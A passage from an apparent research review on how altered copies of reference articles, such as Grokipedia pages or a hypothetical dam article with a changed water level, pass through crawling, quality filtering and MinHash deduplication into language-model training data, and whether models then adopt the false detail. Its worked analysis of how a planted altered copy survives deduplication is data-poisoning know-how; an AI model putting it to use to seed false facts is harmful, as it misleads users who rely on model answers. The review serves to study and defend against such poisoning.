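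The experiment also compared Grokipedia with another AI-written encyclopedia rather than with Wikipedia, so it does not show how many errors Grok added to the articles it copied. If Grok had corrected a real mistake in Wikipedia, the first test would have counted the correction as refuted. A figure that was right when Grok wrote the article but that Wikipedia had since updated might also have been counted as refuted. An invented detail that Wikipedia never mentions, however, would have been counted as lacking evidence, so the true rate of false statements could be well above 1.8%.

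### What Grokipedia got wrong and what it improved

People who know a subject well can spot errors that such a test would miss. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reported 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article. He traced only seven to details that Grok seemed to have made up. Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors.

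A second Grokipedia article merged the journalist with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. It gave the journalist a 19-year career in the minor leagues before his Pulitzer Prize. Many of the statements may have been true of one man or the other, so a fact-checker who looked them up separately might have confirmed them.

Even so, Adair thought that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. He said that the Wikipedia article on him focused on trivial events, played down bigger ones and included no criticism of his work. He found that AI was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and could add missing context and balance to Wikipedia's articles.

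Triedman and Mantzarlis also found an improvement in the article on the Canadian actress Ellen David. Wikipedia described her career in one very long sentence listing her films. Grok replaced it with a readable summary and put her roles in a table. In *Grokipedia*, his review of the first version, Sanger called the writing "OK" and traced several inaccuracies to bad sources that Grok had relied on uncritically. An AI developer who excluded the whole site would lose the better passages along with the errors.

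### Slant and the question of intent

Slant is different from factual error, because a writer can favour one side using only true statements. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates which side a sentence's author supports. It put the probability that the author supported conservatives near 0% for Wikipedia's sentence and near 100% for Grokipedia's. But the added words may simply describe DeWine accurately.

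Koch and Posztos ran the program on the biographies of American politicians in February and November 2026. In the February sample, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. As politicians' voting records became more conservative, the apparent rightward lean of their biographies rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also warn that the program cannot distinguish taking a side from describing somebody else's position.

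Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four language models to rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though Grok's ratings of the two differed the least. This agreement is more informative than the percentages, which depend heavily on the model used. Anthropic's Claude rated only 25% of articles as neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 86.9% as neutral.

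The direction of the slant depends on how it is measured. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that the news outlets cited in Grokipedia's rewritten articles were on average further to the right than Wikipedia's, but still mostly left-leaning. Eibl and colleagues used a classifier on six pairs of articles and, according to Vlahos and colleagues, also found that both encyclopedias mostly framed topics from the left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently further to the right. Six pairs are too few to draw strong conclusions about the whole site.

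None of these studies can show what xAI intended. Musk presents the project as a correction of bias, and someone who shares his view of Wikipedia might expect a fair rewrite to move to the right. Triedman and Mantzarlis concluded, with qualifications, that Grokipedia is an ideological project, partly because of Grok's changes to articles on controversial subjects. Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States, for example, defined the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in mainstream news.

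Koch and Posztos tested the narrower suspicion that Grokipedia favours politicians whom Musk supports. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. Grokipedia's biographies moved right by about the same amount in both groups. This counts against favouritism towards those candidates but does not rule out a broader political aim. The slant could come from xAI's instructions, the sources Grok uses, Grok's training or a mixture.

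### The halt in editing

For the first few months, Grok typically decided on a suggested edit to Grokipedia in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported that August, in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, that the decisions had stopped around 24 April. They examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found none that Grok had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. About 13,000 were still pending.

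Grok seemed to have stopped changing articles altogether. DiResta and Robertson compared archived snapshots of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the main text was the same in every one. The article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June. Grokipedia's articles were therefore going out of date, which is another possible reason for any difference from Wikipedia.

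The site's edit history was also an unreliable record of which edits Grok had accepted. Grok appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, which removed many of the passages that readers' suggestions referred to. The software then relabelled some accepted edits as rejected, even where their content was still in the article. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits later appeared as rejected.

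Editing resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from 30 September, said Grok was checking some articles again and processing readers' suggestions. Adair also dates the restart to late September.

These changes make the early measurements a less reliable guide to the current site. Vlahos and colleagues found that the articles they studied on politicians shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the next. Mehdizadeh and colleagues say newer versions appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. The slant was more stable. Koch and Posztos measured almost the same average shift for the same politicians in February and November, before and after the March rewrite.

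### How often AI assistants cite Grokipedia

DiResta and Robertson give figures from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. In March 2026, Ahrefs reported about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. It reported roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Koch and Posztos repeat the Grokipedia figure, but they took it from DiResta and Robertson, so it isn't independent confirmation.

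The Ahrefs count is worth following up, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often assistants cite Grokipedia. Such totals depend on which questions the assistants are asked and how often, and a set heavy on American politics or Musk's companies would probably produce more Grokipedia citations than one about chemistry. To measure the rate, researchers would need to ask several assistants the same published set of questions on different dates and record every source cited. They would also need to read the answers, because an assistant can cite a page without repeating its errors or link to both encyclopedias for the same fact.

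DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits to Grokipedia in June 2026, but the site's own counter showed more than 83 million views since the launch for its article on Barack Obama alone. These numbers are hard to reconcile if the counter records only human readers. Crawlers and other programs may account for many of the views, but the counter does not show how many, or whether any of those programs were collecting text for an AI model.

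## How altered copies pass through crawling, filtering and deduplication

Crawlers collect far more pages than developers use to train models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, chose the training data for a family of open language models. The institute started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, up to the end of 2024, and trained on about one page in eighty.

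| Stage | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Chosen for the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters remove the most pages, but they don't check facts. They drop spam and adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that are very short, very long, or full of symbols or repetition. The invented article on the dam would pass whether it gave the maximum safe water level as 84 or 94 metres.

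### Fetching a page and extracting its text

A developer who relies on Common Crawl gets only the pages that its crawler fetched. Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can restore a missing page. An altered copy that the crawler misses does no harm through Common Crawl. But if the crawler misses the original article and fetches the altered copy, the collection may contain nothing that contradicts the figure of 94. Copied text is certainly common in the crawl. Alshomary and colleagues found 1.6 million cases of reused Wikipedia text in the part they searched.

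Software then has to separate the article from the menus and advertisements around it. Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it contained too much menu text. They extracted the text from the raw pages instead, and models trained on the result performed better.

Extraction can also remove clues to where a text came from. The developers of several collections use tools that strip headers and footers, and many copying sites that credit Wikipedia do so in the footer. Grokipedia's licence notice, for example, was in a footer. After extraction, a properly credited copy may look the same as an uncredited one.

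### Filters modelled on Wikipedia

Developers have long used Wikipedia as an example of good writing when deciding which web pages to keep. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained simple language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and measured how well they predicted each web page. The measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *N* words, it is

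exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the *i*-th word, given the words before it. Wenzek and colleagues used the scores to sort the pages in each language into three equal groups. Well-written journalism tended to land in the group closest to Wikipedia, while chatty blog comments and specialist forums often landed in the furthest. They kept all three groups because even the last contained useful text.

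Their models predicted each word from only the previous four words or pieces of words. Changing 84 to 94 would therefore affect at most five predictions, for the number itself and the four words after it. Even if all five became ten times less likely, the perplexity of the 600-word article would rise by only about 2%. It could also fall, because four words of context aren't enough to determine the right water level for this dam.

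For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into types, to tell ordinary web pages from good examples that included Wikipedia and books. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) lists several later models whose developers did something similar, including Google's PaLM and Meta's first LLaMA. For Llama 3, Meta used a classifier to find pages that Wikipedia might cite, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

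An ideal classifier of this kind gives a text *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where the two probabilities are how likely the text is to occur among the good examples and among ordinary web pages. One changed number has little effect on either. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on pages selected this way and found that they usually answered school science questions better. But they concluded that what the classifiers call quality is closer to similarity in style or subject. A filter can evidently improve a model without checking any facts.

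### What newer filters look for

Many developers no longer use Wikipedia as their main example of good text. The Olmo researchers trained their classifier on simple explanations from a Reddit forum and on chatbot-style questions and answers. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational selection from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict the ratings.

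These newer classifiers can still favour Wikipedia's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with Nvidia's. Between 5% and just over 7% of the texts scored 2 or less before the rewrite and reached the usual pass mark of 3 after it.

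Some of that increase may be justified, because the rewriting could also have made messy pages clearer. But the increase appeared in all 26 subject areas tested. An altered copy of a Wikipedia article already has this advantage, because it keeps nearly all of Wikipedia's wording.

All three classifiers accept at most 512 tokens at a time, and a 600-word article is roughly 800 tokens. If the software cuts off the rest and the water level is near the end of the article, the number won't be in the classifier's input, so the two versions will get exactly the same score.

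Outside English, some filters are calibrated on Wikipedia. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, with limits for each language on features such as short lines and repeated characters. For one group of rules, the developers set each limit so that it would reject exactly a tenth of a reference text, which was Wikipedia in languages that have one. Most Wikipedia articles therefore pass each of these rules, and so do close copies of them.

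Few quality filters try to measure accuracy. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored pages for writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, but not for factual accuracy. *CORTEX* (2026) does include factual accuracy among its criteria. This may catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but a program given only the altered page cannot tell whether the dam's figure should be 84 or 94 unless it already has information about the dam.

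### How software recognises near-duplicates

Deduplication is more promising because it compares pages with one another. The software first cuts each text into shingles, or runs of consecutive words. With five-word shingles, the 600-word dam article has 596, one starting at each word except the last four. Changing 84 to 94 changes the five shingles that contain the number and leaves the other 591 unchanged. If no shingle occurs twice in an article, the two versions together contain 596 + 596 − 591 = 601 different shingles. Their Jaccard similarity is 591/601, or 0.983.

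Counting the shared shingles for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so developers estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The software applies the function to every shingle in an article and keeps only the smallest number. Each of the 601 different shingles in the two articles is equally likely to give the smallest number. The articles' results match exactly when that shingle is one of the 591 they share, so the chance of a match is 591/601, the same as the Jaccard similarity.

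Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions, which gives each page a signature of 112 numbers. They divide the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers and count two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. This is fast because the software only has to look for identical bands. For two pages with similarity *s*, a signature of *b* bands with *r* numbers each gives a match with probability

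1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With FineWeb's settings, two pages with a similarity of 0.7 have a 56% chance of matching, and at 0.8 the chance is 92%. For the dam articles, all 8 numbers in a band agree with probability 0.983⁸, or about 0.874. Each band therefore has about a 0.126 chance of failing to match. The chance that all 14 fail is 0.126¹⁴, or about one in four trillion, so the software will almost certainly match the two articles if it compares them at all.

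Leftover menu text would lower the similarity more than the changed number would. If extraction left 100 extra words on one of the pages, the similarity would fall to 0.84, but the pair would still have about a 98% chance of matching.

These settings are still used in *FineWeb2* and in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish collection. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) used 14 bands of 9 in *Essential-Web v1.0*, which would miss the dam pair about one time in a trillion.

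But a match shows only that the two pages are nearly the same, not that they disagree about the water level, and developers usually regard such small differences as unimportant. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) praises MinHash for finding licences that differ only in specific names. Wenzek and colleagues replaced all numbers with a placeholder before comparing paragraphs, so the sentences with 84 and 94 would have looked identical. Li and colleagues added a second check to catch pages built from the same template with different figures, such as salary calculators for different states. These methods are all good at removing clutter, but they would also treat the changed water level as clutter.

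### Which version survives

Suppose a crawl contains the original dam article, 18 exact mirrors and the altered copy, and the software groups all 20 pages as duplicates. Penedo and colleagues keep one page from each group at random, so the altered copy has a 1 in 20 chance of being kept.

However, they deduplicate each Common Crawl release separately. If the same 20 pages appear in 20 releases, the software separately picks one page from each release, and 20 versions of the article enter the collection. On average, one of them will be the altered copy, and there is a 64% chance that the altered copy will appear at least once. Deduplication reduces 400 pages to 20, but the altered copy's expected share is still 5%.

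Penedo and colleagues made this choice because models trained on text deduplicated across all the releases together performed little better than models trained without deduplication. In one release from 2013, they found that the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text that was removed. It had more advertisements and lists of keywords, apparently because good pages were more likely to appear again in other releases.

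Hojel and colleagues also deduplicated each release separately, which can leave a lot of repetition. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, researchers took 79 million English-language state media articles from FineWeb. Keeping only the latest version from each web address left 21 million.

Other developers choose between duplicates by age. The *MoganBert-TR* researchers deduplicate each month's pages and then compare them with everything already in the collection, which in effect favours the version that arrived first. If the altered copy arrived first, the original would be removed as the duplicate. The Olmo researchers instead keep the page with the latest crawl date. This helps when a page has been corrected, but the crawl date only shows when the crawler visited. A stale or altered copy fetched in December would be kept over the current original fetched in November.

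*FineWeb2* goes back to keeping one page from each group of duplicates across all releases, but may then repeat that page up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on how many duplicates the page had, because pages with a moderate number tended to be of better quality. If the altered dam article were the page kept, it could be repeated more often because of the mirrors of the original that were removed as its duplicates. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) similarly treats a document's presence in several datasets as a sign of quality.

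A developer could instead rank the sources and keep the version from the highest-ranked one. This would protect the original only if Wikipedia ranked above the copying site and the Wikipedia page was in the group of duplicates.

### Pages that the software never compares

The one-in-four-trillion chance of a miss applies only if the two dam articles go through the same comparison, which they probably would not in Olmo's pipeline. Its researchers first removed exact duplicates across the whole collection. If the 18 mirrors had exactly the same extracted text as the original, only one of those 19 pages would be left. The altered copy would also stay because its text was different, so a 19-to-1 majority for the correct figure would become a tie.

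They then divided the pages into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates within each part. If the division was random, the two remaining dam articles had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part. If they were in different parts, the software would not have compared them and would have kept both.

The last step, cutting repeated passages, could still catch the altered copies. The researchers removed repeats of any passage of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), along with short bits of text between two repeated passages. If the water level was in the middle of the article, the software would cut the text on both sides of the number from one version, and the number too. But the researchers split the data into 57 parts and looked for repeats within each part separately. If the data was divided at random in both steps, there is about a 95% chance that the two articles were never in the same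 part.

Real mirrors differ more than the invented ones because extraction often leaves in a stray heading or menu item, so some would survive the first step. The example still shows that the order of the steps matters, because removing only exact duplicates first can erase the evidence that the good copies agree while keeping the altered copy.

### Adding Wikipedia separately

Many developers also add Wikipedia from its official dumps, which often puts the correct figure back in the collection. But Olmo's dumps date from March 2023, while its web pages run to the end of 2024. If the dam's limit rose from 82 to 84 metres in June 2023, the model could learn 82 from the dump, 84 from a recent mirror and 94 from the altered copy.

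The original might not be in the final mix. The researchers had 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks but used 4.24 million, about 64%. These made up 0.04% of the tokens in the mix, while web pages made up 76%. The researchers also repeated web pages with high quality scores, which might include a copied encyclopedia article.

*Olmo 3* describes deduplication among the web pages and, separately, among academic PDFs. For the Wikipedia dumps, it mentions only removing the formatting and dropping pages of 25 words or fewer. The altered dam article would therefore not be compared with the Wikipedia text that could reveal the changes. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes deduplicating most of its datasets but not the small ones confirmed to be high quality. This exemption protects good text from accidental deletion, but it may also leave web copies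 of that text in the collection.

Near-duplicates can also remain when two web collections are combined. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix that combines FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline, another filtered web collection. Its developers did no further deduplication and state that near-duplicates between the two remain. One collection might contain the original dam article and the other the altered copy, even if each was carefully deduplicated separately.

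None of these pipelines was tested with a planted altered copy, so the percentages for the dam come from the published settings and simple assumptions. They show what the software would do with such a page, but not how many such pages real collections contain.

### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

The best recent evidence on manipulated text in this supply chain comes from propaganda sites. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported an audit of Common Crawl that looked for content from several Russian and Chinese operations, including the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

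The site itself was growing even faster, and it published a list of its pages that made them easy for crawlers to find. Forty thousand pages are still very few in an archive that adds roughly 2 billion a month, but they could matter more on a narrow subject that few others write about.

DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned some of the archived material. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues text and has not been trained to chat. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. They could not test most of the Pravda material this way, because the network published it after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

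A January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text was in the model's training data, though it doesn't show which copy the model learned from.

DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving probably explains the result. But according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta removed repeated web addresses and near-duplicates across its whole dataset, which should have reduced 17 captures of one page to one. Other versions of the article, from other sites, may have stayed in the dataset, or the deduplication may have missed some captures.

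Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from Reliable Russian News, a site run by Doppelganger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the material it tried. Meta's filters may have removed the pages. The model could also have trained on them without memorising them, since models can't reproduce most of their training text. The test is therefore much better at showing that a text was in the training data than that it was not.

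A site's design can also keep its text out of Common Crawl. DFRLab checked several pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media content, and found that Common Crawl's copies lacked the article text. The sites used JavaScript to load their articles after the page opened, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript. Press releases on the same network didn't depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one of them, about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

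These propaganda sites differ from altered encyclopedias in that their articles are mostly not near-duplicates of a trusted text, so the audit provides little evidence of how deduplication would treat the dam article. A developer can also block a known propaganda network by its web addresses, while an altered copy may be on a little-known site. But the crawler treats both kinds of site alike, so altered copies could also be archived in large numbers, stored as empty pages or removed before training.

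DFRLab's test would need a small change to work on altered copies. A model trained on the original dam article and a model trained on the altered copy instead could both reproduce the 599 words that the two versions share. The researchers would have to check whether the model produced 84 or 94 for the one word that differs.

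## Whether models trust text because it looks familiar

An altered copy must reach a model and then change its answers, and the usual worry is that the second step is easy. The model may have seen nearly all of the altered dam article's text many times, so it might accept the false water level of 94 metres along with the rest.

The worry that models trust text because it looks familiar, where "trust" means only that the text influences the model's answer, combines three claims: that models read familiar wording more accurately, that they give more weight to sources they recognise, and that they accept a false detail because the text around it is familiar. Researchers have found some evidence for the first two. Only the third would give an altered copy a special advantage, and a good argument against it is that a model that remembers the original article may also remember the original figure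 of 84.

### Reading familiar wording

Wikipedia's editors keep rewriting articles after developers have trained models on them. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used these edits to test whether models read unfamiliar versions less well. They took passages from six sets of reading questions, collected other versions from Wikipedia's revision histories, and tested eight models whose training data is public. They measured how similar each version was to the article in the model's training data. They also asked every question without the passage and discarded those the model got right, so that a correct answer had to come from reading the passage.

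Accuracy generally fell as the passages moved away from the training text. On a set of yes/no questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, answered 71.1% correctly when a passage's similarity to the training text was between 0.9 and 1, but only 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The drop was smaller on questions that required combining several facts. Doctoral students who answered from the edited passages showed no consistent decline, which suggests the edits had not simply made the passages worse.

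A score of 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had discarded the questions a model could answer without the passage. On the remaining questions, the model's own answer was wrong or missing, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated that answer would score close to zero. The models may therefore have relied on memory when the wording was unfamiliar. But some of the most heavily edited passages may also no longer have contained the answer, because for the yes/no questions the researchers removed only passages shorter than 56 characters.

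A model should read the altered dam article about as well as the original, because the two are so similar. Any advantage from familiar wording would be over a text that states the same facts in different words, such as an engineer's report. The study also provides little evidence about belief, because it measured whether models could find a true answer in a passage, not whether they would accept a false one. Its largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

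### Ranking text that is easy to predict

Many retrieval systems use a dense retriever, which ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. Developers usually build these retrievers from language models, so a retriever might favour text with low perplexity, which is text the language model can easily predict. Any passage that resembles the model's training data could therefore rank higher.

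In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying degrees of randomness in its word choices. Less random rewrites had lower perplexity, and ANCE, a common retriever, gave them higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections tested. The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of perplexity from that of small changes in meaning. Lower perplexity significantly raised scores in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, though the researchers describe the effect as relatively weak. The method assumes that machine rewriting affects scores only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a passage clearer, the regression overstates the effect of perplexity.

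Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, give a different explanation for retrievers' bias toward machine-written text, which they attribute to training. They mixed human passages with machine-written versions of the same passages and compared their rankings. Before any training on search questions, some retrievers favoured the human text and others the machine text. Among retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions and matching passages, the machine text did better at the top of the ranking in seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection. Contriever, for example, favoured human passages on scientific claims before this training and machine-written ones afterwards.

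They also measured how often a retriever gave the higher score to the passage with lower perplexity in each pair. If perplexity had no influence, this would happen about half the time. For Contriever on the scientific claims, it happened 42.2% of the time before the extra training and 46.1% after. The retrievers' tendency to score machine-written text higher therefore seems to depend on their training, and perplexity explains it poorly.

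Neither study tested text that a retriever had memorised. But the dispute hardly matters in the dam case, because the original and the altered copy have almost the same perplexity and embedding and so should rank almost equally.

### Learning which sources are useful

Two older experiments show how a model could learn during training to treat some sources differently from others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of famous people with made-up strings such as "xyz". They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these strings, and on statements of who each string stood for. Every statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag agreed with the answers, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra where the answers described a queen, while those with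 the other tag contradicted the answers.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new strings, using both tags but no questions or answers. All the new statements were correct, whichever tag they carried. The model later answered more questions correctly about the strings introduced with the previously reliable tag, because the earlier training had taught it to learn more from statements with that tag.

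In another version, statements with the good tag were usually but not always true. When a large enough share were true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true statements with the bad tag. A reference work that is accurate except for one number poses the same danger. But the differences were small, and in one test a tag the model had never seen before worked better than the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

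*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) examined how much knowledge a model can store. The researchers trained models on invented biographies mixed with seven times as much junk text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Putting the same special token in front of every biography, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The models learned to prioritize text with the token without being instructed to. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without the token.

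None of the biographies in this experiment contradicted one another, so it tested how models store facts rather than how they choose between conflicting ones. Both experiments also used an explicit label, which an altered copy on another website would lack. If a developer trained a model on text with web addresses attached, the addresses would probably help the real Wikipedia article but not the copy. Without addresses, a model could recognise Wikipedia only by its style and wording, which the copy shares. Neither experiment tested whether style can work as a label.

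### Recognising a publisher's name

Source names affect the judgments of finished models. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with scientific journals and online shops. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain names, and telling them to disregard the source mostly failed to stop this.

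Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. But recognition was uneven. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit these preferences by imitating a trusted name.

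Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested models that read pages as images. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of "yes" rather than "no" was about 99.8% for the *New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The name would be expected to matter, since the question asks about the source. It is more worrying that a respected name could outweigh warning signs in the article itself, such as poor sourcing.

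Liao and Cao found that, across seven models, an outlet's name, logo or web domain could override the content, but a named author, an appeal to authority in the text or the page layout could not. This is fairly reassuring, because altered copies imitate a reference work's text and perhaps its layout but usually have a different name and domain. The main exception may be a copy that obeys Wikipedia's licence, because it has to name Wikipedia.

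Naming a source may make a model more likely to accept a claim, even if nothing proves that the claim came from that source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when it appeared as the output of a tool than when a user suggested it. All nine also adopted it more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" the number than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" that number, with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points.

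No calculator had produced these numbers. The models had only the text to judge by, so anyone who can write the text can claim the extra authority. A line at the top of the altered dam article saying that it comes from Wikipedia might work the same way, but the result for a calculator may not carry over to an encyclopedia, and changing the name of the tool made little difference in the experiment.

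### When the model remembers the original

When a model has memorised the dam article, the familiar wording leads it to predict the correct figure, 84, so 94 should stand out more than it would in a newly written article. If so, familiarity protects the model. This only works if the model has retained the number itself, and for an obscure dam it may have retained the subject and the style but not the water level.

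Some evidence that familiar text can remind a model of what it learned in training comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). They gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models generally gave the remembered answer more often. In tests on Pythia, a family of open research models, they also inserted other text between the false statement and the question. Wikipedia's description of the country, with the capital blanked out, made nearly all the models less likely to give the false answer. Unrelated text about plant cells made the medium and large Pythia models more likely to give it. About 128 tokens of this text raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's share of false answers from 29% to 93%.

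The Wikipedia text may have prompted the models to recall the true capital, but not necessarily because its wording was familiar. A list of other countries' capitals, which isn't an encyclopedia article, also reduced the false answers. Small changes in the question could matter even more than the inserted text. In one model, rephrasing the question changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

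Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, came closest to comparing an altered text with a newly written false one. They first had each model answer a question and write a passage supporting its answer. In one test, they replaced the answer in that passage with another name and gave the passage back to the model. In the other, they gave the model a new passage, written by ChatGPT, that supported the wrong answer. The models, particularly ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, often kept their original answers after reading the edited passage, but they usually accepted the answer in the new passage. When given two newly written false passages and none supporting the original answer, ChatGPT kept its answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 only 8.9%.

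The more familiar text was less persuasive, the opposite of what the familiarity claim predicts, but this may be because swapping a name often produced nonsense. One edited passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. The new passages were coherent and added invented supporting details. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that a fluent passage elaborating the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it. Changing 84 to 94 leaves the dam article coherent, so an altered number would probably be harder to notice than the swapped name in the London passage.

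### False details that already seem plausible

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions based on Wikipedia articles, drug-information pages and news stories. They changed the answer in each text by different amounts before giving it to the models, so many of the texts were in effect altered copies of reference works. On questions it had answered correctly without the text, GPT-4o switched to the false answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

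The models accepted small changes more often than large ones. In one example, where the original drug page gave a maximum daily dose of 30 milligrams, GPT-4o adopted a false dose of 45 but not one of 300. Models were also more likely to adopt a false answer when they were less sure of their own. A change from 84 to 94 metres is an increase of only 12%, smaller than any of the dose changes tested, so models should accept it relatively easily. They would do so because 94 metres is a plausible height for the water, whether or not they had seen the article before.

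In the arithmetic experiments, models accepted a wrong answer more often when it was one they already tended to give. Kawada and Kellis had each model solve a problem repeatedly to find its most common wrong answer. They then suggested that answer to the model and, for comparison, other wrong answers of similar size. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65.4% of the time and the others 6.4% of the time. The difference was in the same direction for all nine models. Suppose the dam's wall is 94 metres high and a model already tends to confuse the wall's height with the water level. An altered copy that gives 94 metres as the water level would then reinforce that mistake.

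Kawada and Kellis describe the combination of memory and evidence with an equation. Applied to the dam, it is

log(*p*₉₄ / *p*₈₄) = *w* × log(*q*₉₄ / *q*₈₄) + *t*,

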